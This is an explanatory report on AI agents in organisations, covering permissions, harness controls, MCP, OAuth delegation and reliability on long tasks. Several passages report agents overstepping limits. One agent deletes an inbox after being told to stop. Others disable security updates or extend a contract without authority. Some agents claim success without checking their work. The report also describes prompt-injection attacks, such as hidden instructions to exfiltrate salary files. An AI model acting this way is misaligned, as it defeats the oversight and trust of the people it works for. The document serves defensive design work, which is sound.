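# AI agents in knowledge-work organisations: permissions and human oversight

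## How an AI agent works inside an organisation's software

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text in response to input) works in steps towards a goal and acts through software. While a chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, an agent can also open the invoice, compare it with the purchase order, correct the record and write to the supplier. The organisation that uses an agent, called its deployer, must therefore decide what the software will let the agent read, change and send (its permissions) and how people will direct, check, stop and correct it (human oversight).

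*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an AI agent as a model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The agencies distinguish agents by their ability to pursue loosely specified objectives without continuous human intervention. Agents are easy to confuse with older office automation, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a usable test, which is whether someone can define success without specifying every step. A script that copies figures from one system to another every Friday fails this test and counts as automation, however many steps it has.

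An invented example is an agent in a university's research-grant office. It reads the office's shared mailbox and the funder's call (the document that sets out what the funder will pay for and how to apply). It takes salary data from the personnel system, drafts a budget in the finance system, emails the partner institutions and submits the application. Nobody can write out the steps in advance, because they depend on the call and the partners' replies, so the work suits an agent by the Forum's test. It fits the six agencies' advice much less well, because they recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while salaries are sensitive and an application can commit the university to a great deal.

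### The working loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes in five steps the cycle that Claude agents follow, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Both concern coding tools, but the cycle applies unchanged to office work.

A run starts when a grants officer types a goal, such as preparing the budget for a particular funding call. The program around the model adds standing instructions, any earlier conversation and a description of each available tool, then sends all of this to the model as text. A tool is one operation that the agent can use, such as reading an email or updating a record. The model's reply may contain a plan (read the call, find the eligible costs, look up salaries, fill in the budget) and a request, in a fixed format, to use one tool, in this case to open the call document. The program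 runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The next reply, now based on the funder's rules as well, contains a request for a named researcher's salary. If the personnel system returns two people with that name, the following reply may contain a request for another lookup or a question for the officer. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request. The program treats that reply as the final answer and returns control to the officer.

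The model only produces text. A program that engineers call the harness opens the files and sends the emails, so that is where an organisation can intervene. Anthropic's software lets the deployer approve some tools in advance, block others, or require a person's consent. When a tool call is refused, the run continues. The model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking one tool therefore reliably prevents an action only if the other tools that could produce the same effect are also blocked.

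An instruction typed to the model is much weaker than a block in the harness. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues at IBM (2026) argue in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* that rules written into the prompt cannot guarantee that the model will comply. Their system intervenes at five points in a run. In a demonstration, a guard blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database before the model received it. When the team simulated a reworded request that got past the guard, the system waited for a person to confirm before running the resulting code. Two of the five points work by adding guidance for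 the model, so the system still relies partly on the model following instructions.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and Anthropic's software sets no limit on steps or spending unless the deployer does. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. In later steps, the model may then have only a condensed form of a condition that the officer typed at the start.

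The agent's closing message may also be wrong, since it too is generated text. As Bolin points out, a software agent's main output is often what it has changed on the machine. In the grant office, that output is the budget in the finance system and the emails in the partners' inboxes, and an officer who has only read "the budget is ready" has not yet checked either.

### Three routes into the organisation's systems

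How the harness reaches an organisation's applications strongly affects what the organisation can observe and restrict. The most orderly route is a connector, a link that exposes an application's tools to an agent. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its *Specification* (2025) defines as an open protocol for connecting language-model applications to external data sources and tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and later gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it.

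*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the United States National Security Agency (NSA), describes how a request travels from the model to a tool and back. Suppose the grant agent needs to look up a salary. The model sends a request to a client library in the agent's software, which turns it into an MCP message. A server in front of the personnel system matches the message to a registered tool, the tool looks up the salary, and the result returns by the same route. The client has already obtained a list of available tools from the server before the request is made, and that list can change while the agent is in use.

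Because this traffic is regular, the organisation can intercept and control it. Yan describes a proxy, a program placed between agent and server, which receives each call and can forward it, block it or hold it for a person. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes this easier for connectors reached over the web by requiring each request to carry the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without opening the message. The details of the call remain in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can identify that the agent is about to send an email, but not whether the recipient is a partner university or a newspaper.

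The Model Context Protocol provides a place for security controls, but others must supply most of them. The NSA found that many implementations have no authentication, that those that have it often do not distinguish permission to read from permission to delete, and that many keep few or no logs. In many cases, an approved server can also change what it does without new approval. A draft of the protocol recommends that developers always let a person refuse a tool call, but it has no mechanism to enforce this. The NSA wrote in May 2026, before the July version tightened several sign-in checks. The announcement of that version lists no requirement to keep an audit log, so the NSA's criticism of logging probably still applies.

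Some applications, such as the funder's web portal in the example, have no connector, so the agent operates the browser or the whole screen. The harness sends the model a picture or text version of the page, the model replies with a click or some typing, and the harness carries that out. The portal receives what looks like an ordinary session under whichever account is signed in. The university can restrict which sites the browser opens, give the account few rights and keep screen recordings. However, a connector can make "submit application" a separate tool with its own rule, whereas on a screen the harness has to recognise the submit button before it can stop the click.

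The last route is direct use of files and a command line, where typed commands operate the computer. In the example, the agent uses this route to read the call and the budget templates in a shared folder. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which folders the agent can write to and whether it can reach the network. Anthropic's software can also restrict the agent to particular commands. A deployer can record each command and its output, but one command may start a script that alters a thousand files, so the record may not show everything that changed.

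When an agent reaches software by more than one route, limits on one route may not apply to the others. Bolin states that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, and that tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits. A grant office that used the sandbox to confine its agent to one folder would not limit what the agent does in a finance system it reaches through MCP.

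### How agents arrive

None of these controls helps with an agent that the organisation does not know about. Agents built into the office suite that staff already use for email and documents are the easiest to know about, and an administrator can usually switch them on or off for whole groups. Central control exists outside the suites too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorises a connector once and staff inherit access through their existing identity groups. This saves a great deal of work, but one decision opens a system to everyone in the group.

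Other agents are finished products that a vendor supplies for one line of work, as Harvey AI is for law. The deployer then depends on the vendor for much of what it can see, and on its own review of what the product connects to. The six agencies use a hypothetical scenario, made up of ordinary steps, to show what can happen when that review is inadequate. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent and gives it broad access. An attacker who compromises the component gains access to account-management functions and then to the neighbouring agents that handle refunds.

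Staff also build agents themselves. The Forum observes that low-code platforms (tools for assembling software with little programming) let employees make agents within their own workflows, and that useful ones spread between teams without planning. Its playbook would bring such an agent under formal governance once it interacts with enterprise systems, operates across teams or takes actions with significant legal, financial or similar effects. The grant office built its agent this way, on a platform that the university licenses, and the agent's access to personnel and finance clearly meets the Forum's threshold for formal governance.

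Individuals also bring in agents without approval. A researcher might click "allow" to connect a personal assistant to a university mailbox, which lets the assistant read what the researcher can read. In an example from the NSA, a user of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, granted blanket access, and the tools could then read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. The employer may see only an entry for a newly connected application, or a session that looks like the employee's own. If the agent runs on a private laptop with copied files, the employer may see nothing.

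### Capability, authority and autonomy

A deployer can set or test three properties of an agent separately, though people often conflate them when discussing how much to trust it. One is capability, which is what the agent can do. If the grant agent produces correct budgets from twenty past calls in a trial, the office has learned something about the agent's capability, but not yet whether the agent should submit the next application.

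The Forum defines an agent's authority as the permissions it has been granted to act, including the right to represent the organisation and, where explicitly granted, the right to make binding commitments. It helps to distinguish permissions set in software from delegated authority, which is the right to act that a person or organisation passes to an agent for a stated purpose. Much of the practical difficulty with agents comes from differences between the two. Suppose the mailbox connector lets the grant agent email any address, but the office has asked it to write only to the partners named in the application. An email to a journalist would be within its permissions but outside its delegated authority.

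Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a human decision. Two universities could run the same grant agent with the same access, so that its capability and authority are identical. At one, the agent drafts the budget and waits for an officer to review it. At the other, it submits the application overnight and the officer finds the receipt in the morning. The second university has far less chance of catching a mistake before the funder does.

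The Forum's working groups report that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do. This finding comes from workshops and interviews with firms already engaged in the subject, so it does not show how common the problem is. It is consistent with agents being sold on their capabilities.

### Three kinds of failure

An agent can make plain errors while doing exactly the job it was given. Shlomov and colleagues tested their agent on 26 back-office tasks and found that, without its added policies, it took a shortcut to summary figures and returned wrong counts. In the grant office, a similar error would be a budget built on last year's salary scale. Permissions offer little help because the agent is allowed to read salaries and fill in budgets, so a person or an automated check has to catch the wrong number.

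Overreach is when an agent acts outside its assigned task without anyone having manipulated it. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The grant agent might find that a researcher's contract ends before the project does, and extend the contract in the personnel system so that the budget validates. Permissions can prevent this if someone thought to give the agent read-only access to that system. Otherwise, an approval prompt (a request that a person allow or refuse one action before it runs) or some other check has to catch it.

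The remaining kind of failure, manipulation through content, comes from outside the organisation. The agent reads text that somebody planted in an email, a document or a web page and treats it as an instruction, which security specialists call prompt injection. The agencies describe phishing emails written to make a mailbox-monitoring agent download malicious software. A partner's budget form could contain a hidden instruction for the grant agent to send the salary file to an outside address. The agent already has everything such an attack needs, because it holds the salary data, reads mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone.

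These categories are harder to separate in practice. If an agent emails salary data to the wrong person, the cause might be a mistyped address, the agent's decision that a colleague would find the figures useful, or a planted instruction. The mail server's log entry would look the same in each case. To identify the cause, the office would need to know what the agent had read before it sent the email.

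## What organisations hand to agents, and how reliably the work is done

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 about their organisations' use of AI. Few other surveys separate agents from AI in general, but this one asked specifically about systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

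An organisation counted as scaling agents if it did so in at least one business function, and no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling them in any one function. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Consumer-goods companies and retailers most often used agents in marketing and sales, while advanced manufacturers used them in supply chains and production.

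Of the 1,490 respondents who described how AI had affected their own work, 1,078 were executives or senior managers, who know what the company has bought but may know less about how much staff rely on it. Respondents' forecasts also deserve some caution, because 32% in the previous year's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and only 14% now report that it did. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in giving the impression that large companies are pulling ahead.

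Of the respondents, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. The question covered all kinds of AI, so the result does not show whether agents pay for themselves. The 37% figure is somewhat surprising, given that 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

### What official statistics add

Government statisticians draw more representative samples than McKinsey does, but they mostly ask about AI of any kind rather than agents specifically. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, and 66% of users used it only to assist with tasks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)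 put overall use between 17% and 20% from December to early May.

In Canada, the share of businesses using AI was 19.2% in the second quarter of 2026, three times its level two years earlier, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The UK's Office for National Statistics reported 35% in June 2026 for businesses with ten or more employees, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of the UK businesses using AI described their use as extensive.

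Statistics Canada comes closest to counting agents, with a category called "virtual agents or chat bots". About 28% of AI-using businesses chose it, or roughly 5% of all businesses, but the category also covers simple chatbots, such as one that answers questions about deliveries on a website. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, commissioned *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses carried out between February and May 2025. Technopolis Group, which helped to run the study, reports that agentic AI was the type that adopters used least, though that finding is now well over a year old.

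Weighting firms by their number of employees can change an AI adoption figure more than a year of growth does. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares two surveys taken about a month apart, in which the Census Bureau found 18% adoption and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found 78%. The Census Bureau's figure counts every firm equally, whereas the Atlanta Fed's weights each firm by its number of employees. According to the ONS, such figures also differ because some surveys measure direct use by workers or particular functions, while others ask senior executives whether the firm uses any AI technology at all.

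Staff also use AI that their employers do not count. The ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that reported using it. Most individual use is modest. In a US worker survey reported in Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), 37% had used AI to search for information or technical help and 32% to write communications or documents. Together, these figures suggest that many large companies have started using agents, but most workplace AI still helps a person who does the rest of the job.

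### Where the extra output goes

Software development offers the best evidence on what agents do to output, because developers' systems record who made every change and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

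By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened before the target. Other things at the company had also changed, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with other developers' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

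The company was also close to an ideal setting, with no cap on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An office whose systems and procedures have accumulated over decades may be more like those older repositories. Spending on the main AI tool per pull request also grew more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

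The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up mainly by sending changes to automated reviewers, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but does not rule out defects that take longer to surface.

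A merged pull request is still some distance from software that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The cumulative effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was:

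| What the researchers counted | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The metric chosen by the company in He and colleagues' study would not have captured most of the shrinkage after the pull request. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps increased, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them, and the data cannot show which.

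Demirer and colleagues account for the shrinkage with a weak-link model. At every stage, work arriving from the stage before has to combine with human effort, and more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when production needs the two in fixed proportions. The estimate here is 0.25. To see how tight a limit that implies, let X be the amount of drafted work and H the human effort that finishes it, give them equal weight for the sake of illustration, and start both at 1. Finished output is then:

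Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If drafts double while people do no more than before, Y rises by 21%. If drafts become unlimited, it rises by only 26%.

In the grant office, the agent could produce budgets far faster than officers do now, but the office would still need someone to check them, partners to reply to emails and a head of department to sign. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over from software to other fields, so the 26% is not a forecast for an office. But the mechanism seems likely to carry over wherever people must finish what an agent starts. The office can add people at the later stages or get drafts that need less checking. The second option depends on how often the agent is right.

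### What counts as a finished task

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems), tests work similar to the grant agent's. It contains 108 desktop workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most tasks require carrying information between two or more applications.

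*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines *binary accuracy* for this benchmark as the share of tasks that earn the full score of 1. *Partial accuracy* is the average score over all 108 tasks, including those the agent left incomplete. An agent that scored 0.9 on every task would have a partial accuracy of 90% and a binary accuracy of zero.

The relevant completion rate depends on whether a person will finish the agent's work. If the grant agent submits applications itself, only full completion matters, because the funder may reject an application for one ineligible cost. If an officer will finish the draft, partial completion has some value, but less than the percentage suggests, because the officer must first find out which tenth is missing.

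Scores also depend on the set-up around the model. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* could use a command line as well as the screen, whereas most of the official baselines used only the screen, so a difference in score between them would partly reflect access. In tasks that require the agent to ask for information or authorisation, a second model plays the user and is always available, unlike a real member of staff.

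Other tests mainly grade the finished work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes one, Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks supplied by experts from 55 professional subfields. Agents operate real software, and graders compare their files with hidden reference answers. This is a demanding test of whether the work is correct. But a grader who sees only a finished budget would also pass one that the agent had balanced by extending a researcher's contract without permission, which is the kind of overreach an employer would most want to know about.

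In the OSWorld 2.0 failures that researchers analysed, agents had trouble keeping track of constraints, retaining intermediate information, noticing hidden changes of state, and checking the result. In the grant office, the agent might forget the funder's cap on travel costs, lose a salary figure it looked up eighty steps earlier, fail to notice that a colleague has locked the budget, or report success without opening the saved file. An agent that is good at budgets can still make these mistakes, and each additional step gives it another chance to do so.

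### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability r, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the agent completes an n-step task with probability rⁿ. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step would complete a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
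| 99% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

An OSWorld 2.0 task takes about 250 steps. To finish half its tasks at that length, an agent can fail only once in roughly 360 steps. To finish nine in ten, it can fail only once in about 2,400. Small improvements at each step produce large improvements on long tasks, which is one reason agents can seem useless for a kind of work and then, a few months later, quite good at it.

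The length of task that an AI model can complete half the time is a poor guide to what an office can leave it to do unattended. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, calls this length the model's 50% time horizon and measures it by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times in five. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work in the task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon would be about one sixty-ninth of it. An agent that completed half of all 1.6-hour tasks would then reach 80% only on tasks of about half an hour, and 99% only on tasks of under a minute and a half. Real tasks differ in more than length, so measured horizons may not follow these ratios.

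Real agents differ from the simple formula in two ways. First, they can recover from mistakes, which the formula does not allow for. If a search returns an error, for example, the model usually tries a different search. If an agent corrects four out of five of its mistakes before they do any harm, its effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2% a step, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%.

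An agent can correct a mistake only if the mistake is visible and reversible. A mistyped folder name produces an error at once, but a budget built on last year's salary scale looks plausible. If the agent has already emailed that budget to six partner institutions, finding the mistake later does not undo the email. An average repair rate can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is if the mistakes it leaves uncorrected are the most serious.

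Errors can also share a cause. For example, an agent might fill in 50 salary lines of a budget from one salary scale, with a 1% chance of opening the wrong year's scale. Each line is still right 99% of the time, but so is the whole budget, compared with 61% if the errors were independent. In the other 1% of cases, all 50 lines are wrong. Because the wrong lines are consistent with one another, an officer who compares a few of them will not notice the error.

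Repeating a task is a weaker safeguard when errors share a cause. If each run has a one in 100 chance of getting a particular salary wrong and errors are independent, the chance that two runs both get it wrong is one in 10,000. But if the cause is a misleadingly named folder, the second run will probably open the same folder, and the chance stays close to one in 100. Tests may have a similar problem. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same model, qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, as the simulated user and in the evaluator, so a misunderstanding common to all three could go unnoticed.

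This also limits what an office can learn from a trial. If the grant agent produced correct budgets for all twenty past calls in a trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the conventional 95% confidence level and assuming the results were independent. If all twenty calls came from the same funder and used the same salary scale, the trial would be even weaker evidence of how the agent would handle the next funder's rules.

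## Whose account an agent uses: identity and delegated authority

The finance system accepts changes only from an account it recognises, so somebody has to decide whose account the grant agent will use before it can edit a budget. The university can lend it an officer's login, put it on a service account that the whole office shares, or give it its own identity and have it act for a named officer. The agent could make the same edits under all three, but the choice matters when someone asks who made an edit or when the officer leaves.

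### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

Lending an agent your own login is the quickest arrangement. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as already common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. The finance log then shows that the officer changed a budget at 2 a.m., whether she did it herself, told the agent to do it or knew nothing about it, so neither she nor the university can prove whether she made the change. The agent can also get into everything else her account opens, including systems unrelated to grants.

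When a university employee leaves, the IT department disables her account and an agent that uses it stops, perhaps halfway through an application. A manager with a deadline may want to keep the account open, but the agent's work would then still be logged under her name. A move within the university is harder to notice. If her new post gives her access to student records, the agent gets that access too.

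A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. According to SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key*, the log of a shared service account typically shows the account and the system it called, but not who made the request. If four grants officers use the same agent, all their work appears under one account name. The agent also uses the account's rights for every request, so a new assistant who isn't allowed to open salary records could ask the agent to look one up. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. TechInformed reports a warning from the six cyber-security agencies that the log of such an action may look legitimate because a trusted agent carried it out.

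A shared account stays active when an officer leaves. An agent using it keeps working, but so does any copy of the key that the officer took, and there may be nobody left who knows what the agent is for. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical case in which each step is ordinary. A hurried team puts a purchasing agent on an existing service account with broad permissions and no named sponsor, and within two weeks the agent has placed orders outside policy and changed suppliers' bank details.

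An agent with its own identity has its own name and credentials, and an officer delegates part of her authority to it. The log can then record that the grant agent changed the budget on her behalf. When she leaves, the IT department cancels her delegations, and a colleague can then delegate to the same agent. NIST favours this arrangement, but it places more demands on the surrounding software. An old finance system with a single "user" field, for example, can record only the officer's name or the agent's.

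The agent sometimes acts when nobody has just asked it to. If it checks the shared mailbox every night, no person has requested that particular check, so only the agent can be named in the log. The university needs a record of who owns the agent, because no officer's delegation covers the action.

### An OAuth grant from request to revocation

Applications commonly handle delegation through OAuth 2.0, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's protocols. It is also the main way of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol. Suppose an officer connects the grant agent to the finance system:

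1. The agent's software sends the officer's browser to the university's sign-in service, with a request that identifies the agent and lists the access it wants.
2. The officer signs in there, so the agent never handles her password. She sees what the agent is requesting and consents or refuses. If an administrator has already consented for the whole office, she may see no such screen.
3. The service records the scope of the grant, which is the list of permissions it covers, such as "read budgets" and "edit draft budgets". This may be less than the agent requested.
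4. The service returns a one-time code, which the agent's software trades for an access token. The software attaches this token to every call. The finance system checks who issued the token, which system it is for, what it permits and whether it is still valid.
5. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The software may also hold a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens without asking the officer again, so a grant can last for months.
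6. The officer or an administrator revokes the grant, and the service stops issuing new tokens. An access token already in use may work until it expires, unless the finance system checks each call with the sign-in service.

Revocation stops future access only. It does not recall a salary file that the agent has already copied.

The harness can hold the token and attach it to calls without including it in the text the model receives. This is worth doing because a model that has never received a token cannot be tricked into emailing it to someone. NIST warns that developers often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent with access to those files could read them.

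Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. API keys, the fixed passwords that programs use to call one another, work the same way, and they often give access to a whole service and have no expiry date.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the software firm Salesloft sold for use on company websites. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support requests. Google's Threat Intelligence Group said the main campaign ran from 8 to 18 August and potentially affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft later said that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

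The attackers didn't need customers' passwords or a second sign-in factor, because customers had already consented when they connected Drift. The attackers exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and cloud-access keys that people had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen material and replaced them. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for every customer.

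A grant office that uses a vendor's agent takes on the same kind of risk. If the vendor stores a long-lived token that can read every budget in the university, an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems can read them all, even if nobody in the office has made a mistake. A token limited to the current application would expose only that application's budget.

Short-lived access tokens help less if the thief also takes the refresh token and the vendor's credentials, because the thief can use them together to get new access tokens. Another IETF standard, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. DPoP would stop someone who found the token in a log file, but not necessarily someone who controlled the server where the vendor keeps both the token and the key.

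### Tokens that name the person and the agent

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, gives software a standard way to put both names in one token. The grant agent sends the sign-in service the token it received through the officer's grant, a credential of its own, and the name of the system it needs to access. The service checks the token and the credential, then issues a new token for that system. The new token's "sub" (subject) field identifies the officer, and its "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The finance system can then apply both parties' limits and log both names.

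The standard also permits what it calls impersonation, in which the new token names only the officer. The log then looks the same as if the agent had borrowed the officer's login. A product that supports token exchange may therefore not identify the agent in its logs, so a deployer should ask the vendor to show a log entry.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several people within one task. The agent's software must then use each person's token only for that person's requests. If the officer asks for a budget and the head of department asks the agent to add a confidential salary, the software must use the head's token for the salary and the officer's for the rest. Using the head's token throughout would give the officer's requests more authority than she has.

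### The overlap rule

An agent's effective authority should be the overlap of what the person may do, what the agent may do and what the task needs. If P, A and T stand for those sets of permitted actions, then:

E = P ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the officer asks the grant agent to draft a budget for one application and send it to the partners for comment.

| Action | Officer may | Agent may | Task needs | Effective authority |
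|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read salaries | All research staff | All research staff | Three named researchers | Three named researchers |
| Edit budgets | All the office's budgets | Drafts only | This application | This application's draft |
| Send email | Any address | Any address | Six partners | Six partners |
| Extend a contract | No | Yes | No | No |
| Submit the application | Yes | Yes | No | No |

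The contract row reflects a careless setting, in which the personnel connector came with write access and nobody removed it. Even if the agent wrongly treated an extension as part of the task, it would be blocked because the officer does not have the right to make one. With a shared service account, the calculation does not include P, so the extension would go through.

It is fairly easy to establish what a staff member may do and what the agent may do, because the university's directory records the first and an administrator sets the second. It is harder to establish what access a task needs, because no system lists it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish least privilege (only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it) when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions.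 One approach is to start with narrow access and have the agent request more when it gets stuck. But NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start to click "allow" without thinking.

Ordinary scopes are often too coarse to express T. For example, the scope "edit draft budgets" covers every draft in the office. With Rich Authorization Requests, another IETF standard, the agent's software can request access to one identified budget instead. The finance system still has to enforce that limit through its rules for individual actions.

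Now suppose the grant agent calls a second agent, which checks budgets against funders' rules. The checker's authority should start from what the grant agent holds for this task, and then shrink to what the checker may do and what the check needs:

E₂ = E ∩ A₂ ∩ T₂

The checker is allowed to read and edit any budget in the university, but this check requires only the draft and the funder's call. The checker therefore gets read-only access to those two documents, with no access to salary records or email. If it calls a third agent to convert currencies, that agent needs only the amounts and the date. Each token should also expire no later than the one before it. Otherwise, the checker could keep reading the draft after the grant agent's access has ended.

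Token exchange can record this chain. The officer would still be the subject of the checker's token, with the checker as current actor and the grant agent nested behind it. Under the standard, however, a system that receives the token must base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The sign-in service, not the finance system, therefore has to work out the overlap when it issues each token. The standard lets the service decide how much to grant.

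The chain also breaks if the checker ignores the incoming token and uses its own powerful service account. The grant agent could then have the checker edit a budget that the grant agent itself has no permission to edit. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an agent in place of the assistant.

Under this rule, if the checker needs a database that the officer cannot open, the overlap is empty and the check fails. Someone with access to the database then has to authorise that step separately. This will sometimes be a nuisance, but without the rule, officers could use an agent to get access that the university has decided not to give them directly.

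Even a correct overlap limits only access, not what someone can infer from the result. Booth and colleagues ask whether a user is authorised to see what an agent produces by combining sources. If a draft charges a partner £14,000 for 20% of a researcher's time, anyone who reads it can work out that she costs £70,000 a year. The agent may have been authorised to take every step that produced the £14,000 figure.

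### Where the standards and products stand

Most of the parts already exist, though some are still in development. NIST's August post recommends building on OAuth and related standards, and names several additions that bear on agents:

| Specification | Body | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF | An organisation's sign-in service can vouch for a user to another application |
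| Transaction Tokens | IETF | Details of the original authorisation travel along a chain of calls |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | IETF | Running programs can prove their identity across different systems |
| Authorization API (AuthZEN) | OpenID Foundation | An application can ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action |

NIST describes WIMSE and the Identity Assertion grant as emerging standards. The OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, has a community group on identity management for AI, and that group's threat-modelling team produced the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

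NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds worked examples from commercial products and plans to do the same for agents. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project on agents inside organisations, including those that manage calendars and draft policy documents. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would give a grant office little help with an unfamiliar agent that writes in on behalf of a prospective partner.

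The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST then published ten design tenets on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as calling for agents to have their own accountable identities, traceable to whoever launched them, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. In November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The main deliverable, a practice guide with tested configurations, is still to come.

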